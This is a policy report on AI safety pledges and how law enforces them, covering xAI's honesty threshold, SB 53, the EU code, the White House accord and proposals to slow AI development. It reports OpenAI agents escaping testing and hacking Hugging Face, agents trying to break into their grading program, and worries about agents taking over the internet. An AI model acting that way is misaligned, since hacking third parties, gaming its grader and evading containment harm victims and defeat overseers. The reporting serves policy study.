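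A breach is easier to see when the pledge includes a number. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. Because the model was clearly over the limit, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. The limit may have influenced xAI's training, or the company may have trained the model to pass this particular test. Results on a different honesty test that xAI had not seen would help show which explanation is right.

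The dispute over Grok Code Fast 1 shows that a promise needs both a precise scope and a precise limit. xAI could have listed any exempt models in advance. OpenAI could have promised its superalignment team a stated number of chips each month and let an auditor count them.

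## How law turns pledges into duties

xAI could release a model that exceeded its own limit and then decide for itself that the limit did not apply. Law can give that decision to somebody outside the company. Consumer and investor law treat some broken promises as deception. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union has binding rules for general-purpose AI, along with a voluntary code of practice.

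### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. State attorneys general enforce state consumer laws that work in much the same way.

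Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one that nobody outside has tested. A business that chose the model because of that claim was misled, and the claim is specific enough to prove false. If the developer had promised to involve outside experts "as appropriate", a phrase also used in the Seoul pledge, it would be much harder to prove a breach. Courts tend to dismiss boasts such as "safety is our highest priority" as puffery, because they assume that no reasonable buyer relies on them.

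A company can't always escape a promise by revising it. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programs. The company had promised not to share customers' data, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out data that customers had provided under the old one. There is less reason to hold an AI developer to an old version of its safety framework, because someone who reads the framework has usually given the company nothing in return.

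Deception law also protects customers better than bystanders. A person who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care how the developer tests for biological weapons, in which case a false claim about those tests might not be material. Federal penalties are weak. For a first offense, the FTC can usually get only an order to stop, but it can seek fines if the company then breaks the order. The Trump administration has shown little interest in using the agency against AI developers. In Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump names the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, but not the FTC.

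### The state suits against OpenAI

States have been more active. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the eight states are using the consumer-protection approach that won $942 million from Meta. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

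These eight suits mostly concern harm to users, so they will not settle what a safety framework requires. But they could affect pledges, because the courts may have to decide whether a general assurance of safety is a factual claim or puffery.

California's suit, filed on 16 November, bears much more directly on pledges. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how it tests experimental models. The company had given assurances that it monitored them closely and kept them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that it did not follow its own policies, and that it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

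According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), California argues that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring pledged in its published Preparedness Framework. If a court agrees that this failure made the company's public statements misleading, other developers will have reason to treat their own frameworks as advertising that they must be able to back up.

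The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for each violation. The total depends on what the court counts. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two would owe

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If the court instead counted each of a million Californians who had seen a misleading statement as a separate violation, the defendants would owe $5 billion. California also wants an order changing how OpenAI tests its models, which may matter more than the money.

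The state could win without proving that OpenAI broke a promise, because it also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, a claim that concerns the danger of the testing regardless of what OpenAI had told people. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found, and said that the company would keep working with Bonta's office (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI has instead answered his subpoenas mostly with material that was already public. The case is at an early stage, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

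### Claims by investors

People who buy or sell a company's shares can sue over losses caused by a materially false or misleading statement. They usually have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. But a company is liable for a material falsehood in the documents for its initial public offering even if it believed what it wrote. This stricter standard became relevant to Anthropic when it went public in November 2026.

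Investors have brought such claims over safety before. After an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders alleged that the company had misled them about its safety record. Massey's new owner agreed to pay $265 million to settle the case.

Suppose a developer's prospectus says the company tests every model for dangerous abilities before its staff use it, and a newspaper then reveals that the company skipped the tests. If the shares fall from $80 to $60, investors who bought at $80 could claim up to $20 a share, or $2 billion for 100 million shares. The company could reduce that sum by showing that part of the fall had other causes. Even so, the possible damages are far larger than any penalty in the California or New York safety laws.

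But the claim depends on a loss to shareholders. If a developer skips its tests, releases its model early and makes more money, its shares may rise, leaving investors with no loss to sue over even though the public is in more danger. Companies can also protect themselves by warning investors. Duball reports that Anthropic mentioned "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its prospectus and acknowledged that more autonomous models could do more harm. Investors who have read such a warning will find it harder to argue that they were misled.

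### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Deception law leaves a company free to promise nothing. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state took away that option for the largest developers. Gallagher describes both this law and New York's RAISE Act as building on the companies' own frameworks, because legislators could not have passed anything without working with the industry's existing approach. The main terms, including New York's later amendments, are:

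| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the fullest duties | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Central duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
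| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue for the penalty | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Under SB 53, a framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The company must review the framework every year. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and the extent of outside involvement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

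A covered company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The separate duty to follow the framework has no such exemption, so a company that honestly misread its framework might escape a penalty for saying it had complied but still face one for failing to comply. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalties apply only to large ones.

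SB 53 also limits the kind of secrecy that OpenAI's old exit terms made possible. A developer may not stop employees from telling the attorney general or federal authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the law, or punish them for it, but this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon might therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

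### Breaking a framework or weakening it first

Suppose a large developer's framework promises four weeks of outside testing for biological weapons risk before every release. A rival is about to launch a similar model, and the developer expects a four-week delay to cost it $100 million in sales.

The company could release the model after one week and state in its report that it had followed its framework. That would be at least two violations, one for breaking the framework and one for making a false statement about it. If the attorney general found out and won on both, the company would owe at most $2 million, or 2 percent of what the delay would have cost. Gallagher points out that such sums are small for these companies. In early 2026 Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

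The developer could avoid even that penalty by replacing "four weeks" with "as long as the company considers appropriate" before the release and writing a justification. SB 53 does not require the justification to be good, and nobody has to approve it. The law gives the developer 30 days to publish the new wording and the justification, so the model could be on sale before anyone outside the company had read them. The report published with the model would have to disclose how far outsiders took part in the testing, but a short test would no longer violate the framework.

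SB 53 therefore prevents a developer from keeping a weakened framework secret for more than a month. This has some value, because companies have dropped pledges quietly before. Albertsons and Marriott removed their cage-free promises and left campaigners to discover the change. But the law only makes a company follow its current framework, which may be weaker than the one that persuaded legislators or employees to trust it.

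### Alleged violations of SB 53

The Midas Project, Gallagher's watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards in its framework. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that model. Under the law, a court could decide what the framework meant, which no outsider could do under the Seoul pledge. But only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. When Bonta did sue OpenAI, nine months after the allegation, the title of his complaint cited the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute, not SB 53.

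The attack on Hugging Face exposed a different gap. State officials concluded that it did not meet the threshold for a report under SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI system can break into another company's computers without meeting any of these tests.

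Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover a case like Hugging Face. It would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the company had a commercial reason to ask for it as well as a public one.

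A private group has tried another route, one that doesn't depend on a pledge. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow sued OpenAI in San Francisco in late September, alleging that the attack broke California's computer-crime law. They argue that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do, even if nobody told them to do it, and they want a court order to prevent further hacking. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). If the suit succeeds, developers will have a reason to contain their models regardless of what is in their frameworks, but only to prevent harms that existing law already forbids.

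### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission. Its safety chapter requires a framework that covers at least cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Incident reports are due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

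Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list. In a letter to California that August, OpenAI (2025) cited its plan to sign in arguing that the state should not duplicate the European rules.

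Developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code. A signatory can point to the code as evidence that it complies, while Meta, which has not signed, has to show this in some other way. Leaving the code is therefore very different from leaving an ordinary pledge. When Goldman Sachs left the banking alliance, it had no further duty to the other members. A developer that left the code would still have the same legal duties and would lose its simplest way of proving that it met them.

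The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

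The European rules have limits too. They mainly apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, so they are weaker for a model that only the company's staff use in California. The code also lets each developer propose the level of risk it considers acceptable. The Commission can dispute that choice, but it needs enough skilled staff to do so.

### Whether penalties make companies promise less

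If the law punishes only broken promises, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to make fewer promises. Suppose, for example, that a precise safety promise brings a developer $5 million in goodwill, but there is a 10 percent chance that keeping it will later cost $100 million and the developer will want to break it.

With a penalty of $1 million, the developer makes the promise and breaks it if keeping it becomes expensive, at an expected cost of 10 percent of $1 million, or $100,000. With a penalty of $200 million, it would keep the promise, at an expected cost of 10 percent of $100 million, or $10 million. That is more than the goodwill is worth, so it makes no promise. If keeping the promise cost only $30 million, the expected cost would be $3 million, and the developer would make the promise and keep it. Heavy penalties therefore make cheap promises more reliable but discourage developers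 from making expensive ones, which may matter most in an emergency.

Anthropic's conduct partly supports this worry. The company had endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, so in February 2026 Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without changing the document that the law enforces.

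This is evidence that Anthropic limited its legal exposure, but it doesn't show that the law made the company promise less overall. Anthropic kept publishing the voluntary policy and gave other reasons for dropping the pause. The voluntary policy is also still partly covered by law. Anthropic may weaken it, but SB 53 forbids misleading statements in any document about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic may not falsely claim to follow the policy.

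Supporters of stronger rules reply that the law should set minimum contents, so that a company cannot avoid a duty by leaving it out of its framework. SB 53 specifies only the subjects a framework must cover. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside testing, but the law does not require any particular amount of testing. The European code sets a higher minimum by naming dangers that every signatory must assess, although it too leaves much of the decision about acceptable risk to the company.

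Deciding who should write the minimum is difficult. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that SB 53's flexibility is a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best practices. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical standards but thinks companies should not write them either. In American accounting, an expert nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator sets the rules that auditors apply to public companies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the goals and license competing private bodies to work out how to meet them. But accounting standards drew on decades of experience. A minimum for AI written now might require companies to follow procedures without making their models much safer, as happened with certification in the chemical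 industry.

### Federal proposals and attempts to override state law

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one or simply cancel them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That autumn, 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt, in the annual defense bill. California Attorney General Bonta also objected to a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into overriding state rules (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

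On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. According to Gallagher, the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards in their place. Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of September, when six developers signed the White House accord. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the proposals in an earlier congressional report had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

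Developers can also challenge state laws in court. In late 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and in April 2026 it challenged Colorado's AI law on constitutional grounds (Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*). If a court rules that California may not force developers to publish such information, SB 53's publication duties could also be at risk, depending on the court's reasoning.

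SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a broad federal ban on state AI laws could end the duty to publish and follow a framework. State consumer-protection law might survive because it applies to all businesses, not only AI developers. If it did, states could still sue a developer for lying about its safety measures, but not for ceasing to promise any.

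## Joint pledges to slow development in 2026

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that don't. In February 2026, Anthropic gave roughly this reason for dropping its promise to pause. By the end of the year, the leading developers were discussing how to slow down together, but they had found it much easier to agree on outside checks than on how much to slow down.

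In June, Dario Amodei was already asking for governments to have the power to stop dangerous models and for democratic countries to coordinate (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). The employees' statement on pacing followed in July, and Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. During tests that year, a group of OpenAI's agents also hacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

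### Amodei's three steps

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had convinced him to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents, with no worse intentions, could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet.

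He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access. They check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
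3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first of the three steps was a pledge. Anthropic promised to take it whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to make other companies do the same. The other two steps need other people's consent. But the first step makes the second more practical, because developers that agree on a speed limit will want somebody inside each company to confirm compliance.

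Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. He thinks that current models can teach researchers a great deal about how training goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of this research before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

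### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. According to Berkowitz, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the most guarded of the three, wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

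The three posts endorsed an idea but did not name a speed, a date or a model that the company would hold back, so nobody could later show that Musk, Altman or Hassabis had broken a promise made that day. The posts still had some value. In an assurance game, each company needs some reason to believe that the others would rather restrain themselves than race, and a public statement from a rival's chief executive provides one, even though such statements are easy to make.

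### The White House accord

Seventeen days later, on 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

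The text fills about a page. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces most of it, each company must set up four layers of control:

| Layer | Who does the work | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's staff | Monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and deployment, and make sure that models don't hack other systems |
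| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of the above and see that problems get fixed |

The accord improves on the 2023 White House promises in one important way, since it covers models during training, before a company releases them.

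The pledge is weak in most other ways. The outside auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" (Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026)), but the company decides what they are intended to do. If a developer's only control against hacking were one engineer checking the logs each week, the auditor could confirm that the control was operating as intended as long as the engineer checked them. Auditors of the chemical industry's code checked management systems in much the same way, with no measurable effect on pollution or accidents.

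The accord is a joint pledge about supervision. It sets no penalty, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It contains nothing like the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks remain intolerable. It also does not oblige any signatory to slow down, although the heads of AI at four of them had just endorsed a slower pace.

The fourth layer may matter more than it appears to. Once an auditor has reported a serious fault to a committee of directors, the directors can no longer say they didn't know, and a court or an attorney general can demand the report.

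Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as finished and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu). The text is compatible with both views, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that turning the four layers into law might make sense.

### Deadlines for auditors and boards

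The September text contained no dates. In October a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 3 December it met the six companies, and the White House published these deadlines that evening, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

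| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and dates for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has an auditor. But the list covers appointing people in more detail than what they must find out. Stan points out that the accord doesn't set a date for the auditors to finish. A company could hire one on 31 December and receive its first report a year later without missing a deadline.

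The wording on boards is also softer than the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a statement in which a company only "will aim to" have its committee meet. The standards due in January are internal, so six companies could write six different sets. The companies agreed in September to work on common standards, but these have no date. Until they exist, auditors at Google and xAI may both report no problems while measuring different things.

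### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had outsiders at work by then, so the other four probably have more to do to meet the deadline for auditors. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes Anthropic's arrangement, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six staff of METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
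| Access | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, independently |
| What the company can remove or delay | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's arrangement gives one organization broad access, which is useful when the evaluator doesn't know in advance where the problem will be. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's arrangement brings in groups with different skills. Apollo Research, for example, specializes in testing whether models deceive people, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings. But these groups work within agreed scopes, which can leave gaps. If none of the four agreements covered the security of a particular training run, all four groups could do excellent work and still miss a problem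 with it.

The power to redact could matter more than the lack of a veto, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment suggest. Even a short redaction can remove what readers most need. METR did disclose the removal, so readers knew that its published argument was less complete than its private one.

No law requires either company to have embedded evaluators, so the arrangements depend on whatever the agreements provide and on the embarrassment of ending them. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR cannot. The history of INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, supports him, since its inspectors could turn to a federal regulator with the power to shut a plant.

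Still, an evaluator that cannot impose penalties can help a company's rivals notice a breach sooner. METR now works inside both companies, so it could tell each whether the other was keeping to a joint limit, if both allowed it. But the pacing agreement would then rely on one nonprofit that would be hard to replace, and would be at risk if either company fell out with it.

### Anthropic's delay in November

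On 30 November Amodei went further and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

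He presented these as first steps toward a law. His outline has five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

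The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long each measure would delay dangerous AI capabilities, using a computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay would postpone these capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

The figure is small because Anthropic stopped one thing and carried on with the rest. Its researchers can keep looking for better training methods and use them when the run starts in January, so the model that comes out may be not much later, or somewhat better, than it would have been. Lifland thinks the simulation understates the delay slightly. Waiting periods do more, because they recur with every new model:

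| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of very wide ranges. They also assume the wait applies throughout the period when AI is taking over its own development, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. For the longer wait, the group generously assumed a start in January 2027 and no exceptions for small improvements.

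A delay can also have benefits besides postponing dangerous AI. Anthropic's security team might close a serious hole in those six weeks, which a forecast of arrival dates leaves out. And a company that has tried a 14-day wait will know what it gave up by waiting, which should help whoever has to write a rule for everyone. But on these figures, a six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous AI by only about three days.

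### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman made a different proposal, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass a limit, they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate for the next stage, and the limits would change as knowledge improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

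Such limits need a ruler. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word (a token). If the passage has N tokens and the model gave probability pᵢ to the one that actually came at position i, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

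Suppose the model gave the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its perplexity would be about 2.8, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would be a minimum that no model could go below without approval.

The measure is attractive because it is a single number, takes little computation, and tends to fall steadily as developers add computing power, so a company can often see a limit coming before reaching it. Tests made of exam questions don't give this warning, because a model may fail them all for years and then pass most of them within months.

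Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. Developers don't usually share such figures with competitors. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

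The first and third objections are related. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and use tools. The second stage can make a model far better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. A floor on perplexity would restrict only the first stage, so companies would put their effort into the second. This could increase the danger, because reinforcement learning rewards a high score, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to break into the program that was grading them.

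A developer can game perplexity without lying. Two models that predict a text equally well can have different perplexities, because each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose both models have a total error (the sum of −ln pᵢ) of 300 on the same passage. A company that splits the passage into 250 tokens would report a perplexity of e^(300/250), or about 3.3, while one that splits it into 200 would report e^(300/200), or about 4.5. Measuring error per character would fix this, but a developer could still game the test by leaving the kind of text it uses out of the training data, or by reporting the score of a weaker version of its model.

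A bad measure does more damage to a joint limit than to one company's own policy. If Anthropic fools itself with a poor test, its own models are riskier. If any signatory can fool the others, honest companies may stop restraining themselves as well. Take the assurance game described earlier, in which restraint pays only if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to show restraint too. A developer thinks there is a 45 percent chance that its rival is keeping to the limit, and then learns that the rival has passed the test. Honest companies always pass. If the test catches 80 percent of cheats, the chance that the rival is honest rises to

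0.45 / (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.2) ≈ 80 percent

and restraint is clearly the better choice. If the test catches only 10 percent of cheats, the chance rises to just 48 percent, and the developer races. The rival may have been honest in both cases.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Chips and electricity are harder to disguise than test scores. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, so a cap would permit more capable models every year unless somebody kept lowering it.

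### Competition law

Even if developers agreed on a measure, the law might not let them use it. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually rule that a plain agreement between rivals to produce less is illegal, whatever the rivals' reasons. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for three months, customers would have fewer products to choose from and might pay more for the old ones. Customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses.

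Safety is a difficult defense to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and that a trade group could not overrule that decision on the grounds that competition was bad for the public. AI developers would be making a rather similar argument if they defended an agreement to slow development on safety grounds.

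Some kinds of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. Companies may lobby Congress together for a law that slows them all. Courts are more lenient toward common technical standards than toward limits on output, so a shared test for dangerous abilities would probably survive a legal challenge. Each company may also decide on its own to wait, as Anthropic did in November. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan, though a favorable answer does not stop a state or a customer from suing.

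Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that meet to discuss release dates could easily start discussing prices. A narrow exemption could cover only limits that a public agency had approved, and require that officials attend the meetings and that minutes be published. The fate of the banking alliance and the soy moratorium, whose members faced antitrust investigations, suggests that developers would be unwise to start coordinating without an exemption.

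### Secret training and the choice of a speed

A joint limit also has to cover work that nobody outside the company sees. A developer could keep its public models under the agreed limit and train a stronger one for its own researchers, who would gain the most from it. Embedded evaluators are the best way so far to detect this, but they must be able to see all of a company's computing, including what it rents. They also can't detect a secret training run at another company that has no evaluators.

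Somebody also has to write the standard and judge the results. In early 2025 Hassabis suggested an international agency for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes safety standards for nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites. A public body would take the decision away from the companies and ease the antitrust problem, because competitors would no longer set limits for one another. It would be much harder to run than the atomic agency, because a model is a file that somebody can copy in minutes, and inspectors can't weigh it as they do uranium. Governments would also have to let inspectors into data centers they regard as vital to national security.

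Those who want to slow down disagree about how much. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and hopes for a year or two of extra time. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, longer than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. He wants developers to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail.

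The difference comes from a disagreement about how close researchers are to making much more powerful models safe. A modest slowdown among American companies might be enough if another year of work on current models can achieve this, but it would only delay the problem if researchers are nowhere near knowing how. No experiment can settle this question in advance, so developers could agree on every detail of enforcement and still be unable to decide how much to slow down.

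There has been some progress with China. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. A hotline would not limit the speed of AI development, but governments are unlikely to agree on anything harder if they can't tell each other about accidents.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Late on 12 September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick (Berkowitz). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to suit themselves, for instance by asking for requirements that only the largest firms can afford.

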